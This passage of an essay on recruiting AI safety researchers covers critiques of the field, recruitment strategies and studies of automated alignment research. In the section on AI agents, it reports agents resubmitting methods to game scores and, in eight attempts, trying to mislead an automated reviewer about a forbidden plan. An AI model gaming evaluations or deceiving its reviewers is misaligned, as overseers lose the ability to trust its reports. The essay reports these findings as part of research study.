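People in AI safety know about biased hiring software, though, so it is misleading to call it a blind spot. Many have decided that somebody else should deal with it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that people in the field tend to think of it as being about catastrophe. Effective altruists who give weight to neglectedness have a further reason to leave hiring software alone, because plenty of other people are working on it. The decision to leave it to others may be wrong, and the field certainly recruited people likely to make it.

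The shortage of social science is harder to defend, because the field needs it even if extinction is all that matters. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield told FAR AI that many safety researchers misunderstand human values by assuming that everyone agrees on a list of norms that an AI system could learn. She sees norms as patterns that people maintain through their behaviour and that change when their behaviour does. Her example was the signs telling people to wear a mask, which stayed up long after the pandemic. Most people know they can ignore such a sign in a shop but perhaps not in a hospital. A machine that had learned only the written rule would get this wrong.

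Krueger thinks the same gap led to bad predictions about companies. In an EA Forum comment, Krueger wrote that the safety community had made many predictable mistakes by ignoring structural causes of risk, meaning pressures that push everyone in the same direction whatever their intentions. For example, it had been too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of keeping up with competitors.

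But some people in the field had anticipated this. In his 2018 agenda, Allan Dafoe listed competition as one of four routes to catastrophe and asked social scientists to work on it. Anyone who read the governance papers could have known about the problem, and one of Ford's readers thought her criticisms applied much less to governance research.

Recruitment is a more plausible cause here than for most of the other complaints. Recruiters looked for mathematicians and programmers, and people who have never studied institutions may not notice when the field overlooks them. In AE Studio's survey, men outnumbered women by about nine to one among alignment researchers. Such a narrow mix of people fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A good test would be whether safety teams that hired social scientists then chose different problems from similar teams that did not.

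### Founders and organisers

Ryan Kidd complained, in the 2025 essay that started the dispute over growth, that the field has too few people who build organisations. Kidd thought that the people most worried about AI tend to be sceptical, cautious and fond of theory, unlike those who start companies. The founders of effective altruism and the rationalist community were mostly academics, or technical workers who did not manage others, and they admired original research more than the ability to organise a hundred researchers. EA Forum user guneyulasturker similarly reported a common view that the field's recruiting had become too focused on researchers.

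Kidd helps to run MATS, and he admitted that he had an obvious interest in the question and less evidence than he would have liked. Much of his own explanation also concerns rewards. Researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to advisers than people who start training programmes. Some grantmakers deliberately kept new organisations small, and an influential 2022 memo warned that rapid growth would lower the field's quality. Someone with a talent for starting organisations who joined under those conditions might well have chosen research instead.

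The field also may not lack people who start organisations. McAleese's 2025 headcount found about 1,100 people in some 116 active organisations, or fewer than ten each on average. These figures leave out most of the staff of the big AI companies, but they suggest that people who can expand a group from eight to eighty are harder to find than people who can start one. Weronika Żurek's finding that the field was short of experienced managers supports this.

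The record of the most successful founders the field has influenced is not encouraging, either. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded partly out of worry about safety. Five of FAR AI's interviewees thought the existence of these companies was probably bad for the world, because they may be speeding up a dangerous race. Daniel Filan compared this to people terrified of climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Kidd wants founders of a different kind of organisation, but recruiters would have to find people ambitious enough to build one who would not then decide to build AGI.

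### Avoiding the hard part

These critics all want the field to be broader, more rigorous or better organised, but John Wentworth thinks it is mostly working on the wrong things. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, from December 2024, he compared safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He thinks they choose problems they can make progress on, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive.

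Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect, illustrated by two hypothetical new computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and she moves to governance. Bob works on getting AI systems to debate each other. He has modest results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

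Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between hard problems and easy ones. Each year, 80% of those on hard problems and 20% of those on easy ones give up. After two years, 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 people are still working on hard problems and 50 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32 on easy ones. About 94% of those left work on easy problems, though none of them changed their mind about what matters.

If this is how it happens, recruiting people with different interests would not help much. If 80 of the 100 had started on hard problems, about three would still be working on them after two years, alongside 13 on easy ones. Wentworth proposes recruiting people who are able enough to make progress on the hard problems and so have no reason to give up. He thinks this takes roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics doctorate, and that a machine learning doctorate is usually not as good. He mainly blames effective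 altruism's student clubs, which he says have supplied fairly ordinary science students from fairly ordinary universities.

His second explanation is that researchers flinch when they glimpse the real difficulty and see no way to begin. Within seconds, they turn back to something easier. They come up with reasons for the change later, and friends who treat the easier work as useful help them feel comfortable with it.

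Soares had made a related complaint in July 2022, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He expected that AI systems would eventually become capable across a very wide range of subjects in a short time, and that their good behaviour would not carry over as well as their abilities. Methods that had worked on weaker systems would then fail when people needed them most. He reviewed the field's leading proposals and thought most of them did not address this problem. He found the lack of effort more discouraging than the technical difficulty, since almost nobody seemed to be working on how to direct such a system toward any chosen goal.

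One later reviewer of Wentworth's essay found much of it insightful, including the criticism of student clubs, but thought that people can also do great work by following their curiosity. Another objected to explaining disagreement by opponents' supposed mental failings. He or she argued that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for problems people can solve, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Most respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey had attended leading universities, which also fits poorly with Wentworth's picture, but the survey covered only people whom advisers already thought promising.

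Wentworth praised a theory conference, but one of its organisers did not want to be on his side of what the organiser called a culture war. The organiser wrote that alarming demonstrations may not be deep science, but they probably influence policy much more than theory does.

Other people have explained the move towards measurable work without mentioning who joined the field. One theorist blamed MIRI, the institute that pioneered agent foundations, saying that when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that the whole approach was hopeless.

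In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, blames the way researchers came to justify projects by predicting their effects on the world, a habit he associates with effective altruism. The future could go in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which the project they already like helps. Ngo remembers a colleague arguing that WebGPT, a model that could search the internet, was alignment work because looking things up would make it more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which drew many billions of dollars into AI.

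Ngo's history also makes it hard to blame recruits from machine learning. Paul Christiano did the most to persuade the alignment community to work on ordinary AI systems, and he had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and had written several papers on agent foundations. Dario Amodei, who led the push for larger models at OpenAI, trained as a physicist.

Whether the field is avoiding the hard part depends on whether Soares is right about what is coming. By early 2026 some researchers had become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. A more cautious blog post from March, *The state of AI safety in four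 fake graphs* (2026), argues that models have become better aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, but not by enough to keep up with the higher stakes.

Someone who trusts those measures will think Bob's kind of work is succeeding. Soares expects the measures to become unreliable when capabilities jump, so good results before then would not reassure him. Recruiters have to decide whom to look for before that dispute is settled.

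### Ten more places

If a training programme had money for ten more places, Wentworth would give them to physicists and keep those physicists mostly apart from the current field so that they didn't pick up its habits. Krueger would want the recruits to write for machine-learning conferences, Ford would want them to argue with outsiders, and Kidd would look for people who could run something. The FAR AI interviewees who complained of too much theory might not welcome ten more theorists.

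Ngo now has doubts about Krueger's advice too. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (February 2026), he recalls how badly the ideas of machine-learning researchers and safety researchers fitted together. Machine-learning researchers expected people to give a system its goals through a reward function, so even the idea of telling it what to do in plain English made little sense to them. Ngo had once pushed for safety researchers to adopt the machine-learning way of thinking, and he now considers that a significant mistake.

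Some of the demands are compatible. A psychologist who publishes in journals and knows how to design a control condition would satisfy Summerfield, Krueger and Hadfield, but probably not Wentworth, and might not want to run an organisation.

The programme could also address several of these complaints without changing whom it admits. Its current fellows could add a harmless version of each alarming experiment, and funders could pay for the extra months it takes to get a paper through review.

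## Which way of recruiting works better?

No trial has compared teaching reasoning, arguing about the risk and offering technical problems as ways to recruit AI safety researchers. There are good arguments for each strategy, and some evidence about how each can go wrong.

### What good reasoning favours

Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay about political debate, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, gives a general argument for teaching people to reason. He calls some methods of persuasion symmetric weapons, because they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. For example, a health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker who died of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both films are well made, the truth about smoking doesn't affect who wins. A side that has only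 symmetric weapons, he writes, can at best hope "to win by coincidence". He considers careful argument an asymmetric weapon because, if people do it properly, the side that is right will have the better evidence.

By this standard, a frightening talk about AI is a symmetric weapon. It could draw a crowd whether or not AI was dangerous, and a gifted speaker could draw the same crowd with a talk about the diseases that faster progress in AI would cure. Students who know how to check an argument are harder to win over with a bad one, so if they decide to work on AI safety, that is some evidence that the case for it is sound.

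Recruits taught general reasoning should also be quicker to notice when a plan is wrong. If an AI company announces that its new model passed an honesty test, a recruit who knows only that AI is dangerous and honesty is good may be relieved, while one who asks how a dishonest model would have scored may discover that it would have passed too.

Alexander admitted that this kind of persuasion is slow. It works on one person at a time, and only on people who are almost ready for it, so it wins over far fewer people per hour than speeches or films. He hoped the people it did win over would have disproportionate influence, since he expected many of them to be scientists, writers and community leaders.

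The advantage also depends on conditions that Alexander said might never exist, in which everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise. He compared each person to an instrument trying to pick up a faint signal in a hurricane. If a thousand trustworthy people stand in different parts of the storm, they can average their readings and the gusts will cancel out. But if they all stand in the same place, the same gust will push every reading the same way. Critics say roughly this happens in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a later Slate Star Codex post, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, Alexander was less sure that reason always favours the truth.

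The main problem with teaching general reasoning is that people can conclude that AI risk is serious and still not work on it. Rice, in *Nobody understands what makes people snap into AI safety*, observes that many rationalists believe in AI safety but don't work on it, saying that it isn't their comparative advantage or that the problem looks impossible. In 2016 Rice did not seem to have whatever turns belief into work, but seemed to have it by 2019, and thought nobody understood it well. Direct arguments have the same problem. Among the researchers Vael Gates interviewed, those who accepted the case for AI risk were no more interested in working on it than those who rejected it.

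It is also unclear how much the students' reasoning improved. Slate Star Codex's *The Craft And The Codex* reports a widespread feeling among rationalists that they had made the least progress on rationality itself, while AI alignment had become a developing science and effective altruism large and rich. Yudkowsky had bet on his readers moving to his own cause, so a supporter could say that this shows the plan worked. But if the art of reasoning hardly advanced, better reasoning is less likely to be why they moved.

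### Saying it outright

A student can hear the direct argument in an evening, whereas the Sequences take weeks to read. Speed matters more if advanced AI is close, because a recruit who needs five years to become useful may be too late.

Direct argument is also open about what the recruiter wants. One of Nanda's readers objected that his short pitch left out much of what had convinced them that existential risk was the best thing to work on, and that it ignored effective altruists who had reached other conclusions. Nanda called this fair. But he thought most people who wrote introductions to effective altruism, designed its courses and gave its career advice were longtermists, who had already shaped the material to draw more people into the work they favoured. If he was right, the longer route was never neutral, and students who took it knew less about what they were being recruited to do.

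The direct argument can reach many people, but its reach is limited. In one forum discussion, a behavioural scientist proposed using one-to-one conversations to move researchers making AI more capable into safety work. A critic replied that more than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS in 2019, and that the total was in the hundreds of thousands with engineers included. Several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments without being convinced.

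The critic also argued that converting a few capabilities researchers might still be worthwhile. Suppose each doubling of a field's effort produces the same amount of progress. If 400 people work on safety and 40,000 on making AI more capable, moving 400 people across doubles the first group but shrinks the second by only 1%. Nearly all the benefit comes from the extra safety research rather than from slowing AI down. One of the plan's supporters disagreed, because he believed that fewer than 1,000 people were responsible for most progress towards AGI. If he was right, the effect on AI progress would depend heavily on which 400 people moved.

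It also matters who moves in the other direction, and this is where direct argument has its most serious failure.

### Recruits who went on to build AI

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). The Spectator's *The end is nigh* adds that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

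Altman knew why he had helped to start OpenAI, so his remark is good evidence about that decision. A blog post he published in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, also supports it. In that post he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His comparison with "anyone else" is less trustworthy. Yudkowsky had been publicly warning that companies like OpenAI would get everyone killed, and Altman may have wanted to annoy him by saying that Yudkowsky had caused what he feared.

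The evidence about DeepMind is weaker. Its founders got money through an introduction to an investor, but they may have already wanted to build AGI. One commenter remembered that Yudkowsky had accidentally persuaded one founder to work on AGI, but wasn't certain.

Elon Musk reportedly got the idea for OpenAI at the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015, though a commenter who repeated this could not find a source. Someone who was in the AI-risk scene at the time recalled in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that people there were considering projects like OpenAI, although the most careful thinkers opposed them. That commenter thought OpenAI's donors had probably not been looking for profit, because few people in 2015 expected to make money from AI.

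A warning could have this effect because it tells people that AI could become the most powerful technology in history and that it will be hard to control. Some listeners will believe the first part and conclude that careful people like themselves should build it before somebody careless does. The critic of the plan to convert AI researchers similarly warned that explaining why AI might be a big deal could give reckless people the idea of racing to build it.

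Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". An effective altruist concluded that, if Yudkowsky is right, even a small part in making AI safety popular might have done more harm than all the good the movement has achieved. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was completely wrong, because AGI might otherwise have come from a financial firm or from a large technology company with no interest in safety. Which view is right depends on what would have happened without OpenAI and DeepMind, and surveying recruits cannot settle that.

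The dispute came up when Lightcone, which ran shared offices for the field, decided to close them in March 2023. People debated whether its community had helped to create the leading AI companies. One commenter couldn't see how the offices had contributed, and remembered a strong sense there that bringing AGI closer was bad.

Writing about rationality may have inspired builders too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the warnings because Yudkowsky wrote both, and Altman credited him without naming an essay. The Sequences used AI as a recurring example, so readers could absorb the idea that AGI was possible and important while learning about evidence. Altman's post and The Spectator's account mention interest in AGI and help with funding, but not lessons in probability or bias. The discussion of AI therefore seems more likely to have inspired builders than the lessons in reasoning.

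A course that never mentioned AI would not give anyone the idea of building it, but it might make an ambitious student better at building whatever they chose. It would also offer no protection if the student later came across the idea elsewhere. The participant in CFAR's workshops for computer scientists who ended up making OpenAI's models more capable received both the training in reasoning and the argument about risk. Altman and Yudkowsky also agreed that superhuman AI could end humanity but drew opposite conclusions about whether to build it. If careful reasoning tends to lead people to the truth, it did not do so quickly enough to settle their disagreement.

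### Skill without agreement

Problem-first recruiting is less likely to lead new people to build AI, because most of the people it approaches already work on it. Its great strength is that people who doubt the risk can do the work as well as those who believe in it. Recruiters can therefore approach everyone at a conference like NeurIPS, and many of these people need little extra training.

The main weakness of recruiting people through the technical problem alone is that nothing keeps their work focused on reducing the risk. Even those who don't leave for other problems may produce results that help companies build more capable systems. Interpretability and methods for learning from human feedback, for example, can make AI more useful as well as safer. Recruits who know about the risk can weigh these effects against each other and may decide to drop a project or keep a result private, but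 those who have heard only about the technical problem have no particular reason to consider this.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose Route A teaches reasoning and Route B argues directly about the risk. All these figures are invented:

| | Route A | Route B | Route B, less optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who take up the work | 1% | 3% | 3% |
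| Share of those who add something that would otherwise be missing | 40% | 15% | 10% |
| People who add something | 40 | 45 | 30 |

B recruits three times as many people as A, but a larger share of them would have entered the field anyway or do work that somebody else would have done. B is slightly better than A if 15% of its recruits do work that would not otherwise have been done, and clearly worse if only 10% do. The two routes are equal when the share is 40/300, or about 13%.

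An organisation can fill in the first two rows from its own records. Which route is better depends on the third row, which nobody has measured for any of the strategies. CFAR's alumni study had no control group, and no training programme has published a comparison of its participants with applicants it narrowly rejected.

Even such a comparison might not be precise enough. With 300 people in each group, chance could easily move the result by about eight percentage points either way. If B's measured share were 15%, its true share could still be well above or below the 13% that B needs.

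The table also leaves out recruits who end up building AI. Ryan Kidd estimates that 2% of MATS alumni do so. If the same share of recruits on both routes did, and each cancelled out the work of one useful recruit, A would lose two people and B would lose six, leaving A with 38 and B with 39. But if one of the six founded another OpenAI, that person could matter more than everyone else in the table.

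### What AI agents can now do

AI agents have begun to do some of the work that problem-first recruiters used to offer newcomers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that get around safety rules. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, inventing ways to train a small open model to behave better, and learning from one another's results.

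Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score each method closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model scored 0.4 on an honesty test before training and 0.7 afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 1.0. A method's overall score was the geometric mean of the shares it closed on several tests. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero, so agents could not succeed by improving the model on only one test. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

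For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of them, no human idea both improved the model on every safety test and passed the check on general abilities.

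Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents could repeatedly test and revise their ideas, but the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced person's choice of where to start made no detectable difference on problems of this kind. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

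People still chose the problems, decided how to measure success and set the rules. They also had reason to check for cheating, because Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating involved resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight attempts an agent tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the best methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

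### Judging which work is worth doing

Many important questions about AI safety have no test that an agent can run 150 times. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined one kind of judgement these questions require, deciding which research proposal is better. Groups of four safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident and the two proposals differed by at least two points out of five. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

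The margin of error on each model's score was about ten points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. It seems to have done worst when both proposals addressed the same question. It got 69% of the 74 pairs that addressed different questions right, which implies it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question.

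Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among those who felt strongly confident, and to 77% once Baig and colleagues removed the closer comparisons. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right. One reader of *TASTE* thought the judges did not have enough resources to form a considered opinion.

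Since agents can already search for solutions to well-defined problems, people may be most valuable for choosing problems and for noticing when a convincing answer is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how automated research may contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. If these errors lead a company to believe wrongly that it has aligned its next model, it will probably go ahead with a model it could otherwise have delayed.

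This is a good argument for recruiting people with excellent judgement, since one person who finds such an error could contribute more than many who run experiments that agents can run. But automation also gives newcomers less time to develop that judgement. A teenager who reads Yudkowsky's novel this year may not start work until AI systems can judge proposals too.

None of this shows that a course can teach judgement, however valuable it is. The researchers in *TASTE* may have acquired their judgement through years of work, or the field may have selected people who already had it. When MATS wanted more people with good judgement, it added an optional test of research taste to its 2026 application process, and about 394 applicants took it, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. The test may help MATS find people with good judgement, but it doesn't teach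 them that judgement.

A study of AI models suggests one way that judgement might be learned. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) write that people had "never successfully articulated, taught, or automated" the ability to tell which untested ideas deserve attention. Eleven leading models did barely better than chance when asked to judge research pitches in management, but models trained on journals' past publication decisions did better. The leading models had probably been trained on more advice about good reasoning than any student will ever read, but that advice did not give them the skill that other models gained from many examples of real decisions. If people learn in a similar way, working alongside an experienced researcher may help them more than a general course. But people may learn differently, and journal editors' decisions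 are only opinions about which work is good.

Recruiters could use a test like *TASTE* to evaluate a course. They could randomly assign half of 200 newcomers to take it, then ask all 200 to judge the same proposals. Higher scores among those who took the course would show that their opinions had moved closer to those of current safety researchers. To find out whether their judgment had also improved, someone would have to carry out the proposals and see which succeeded.
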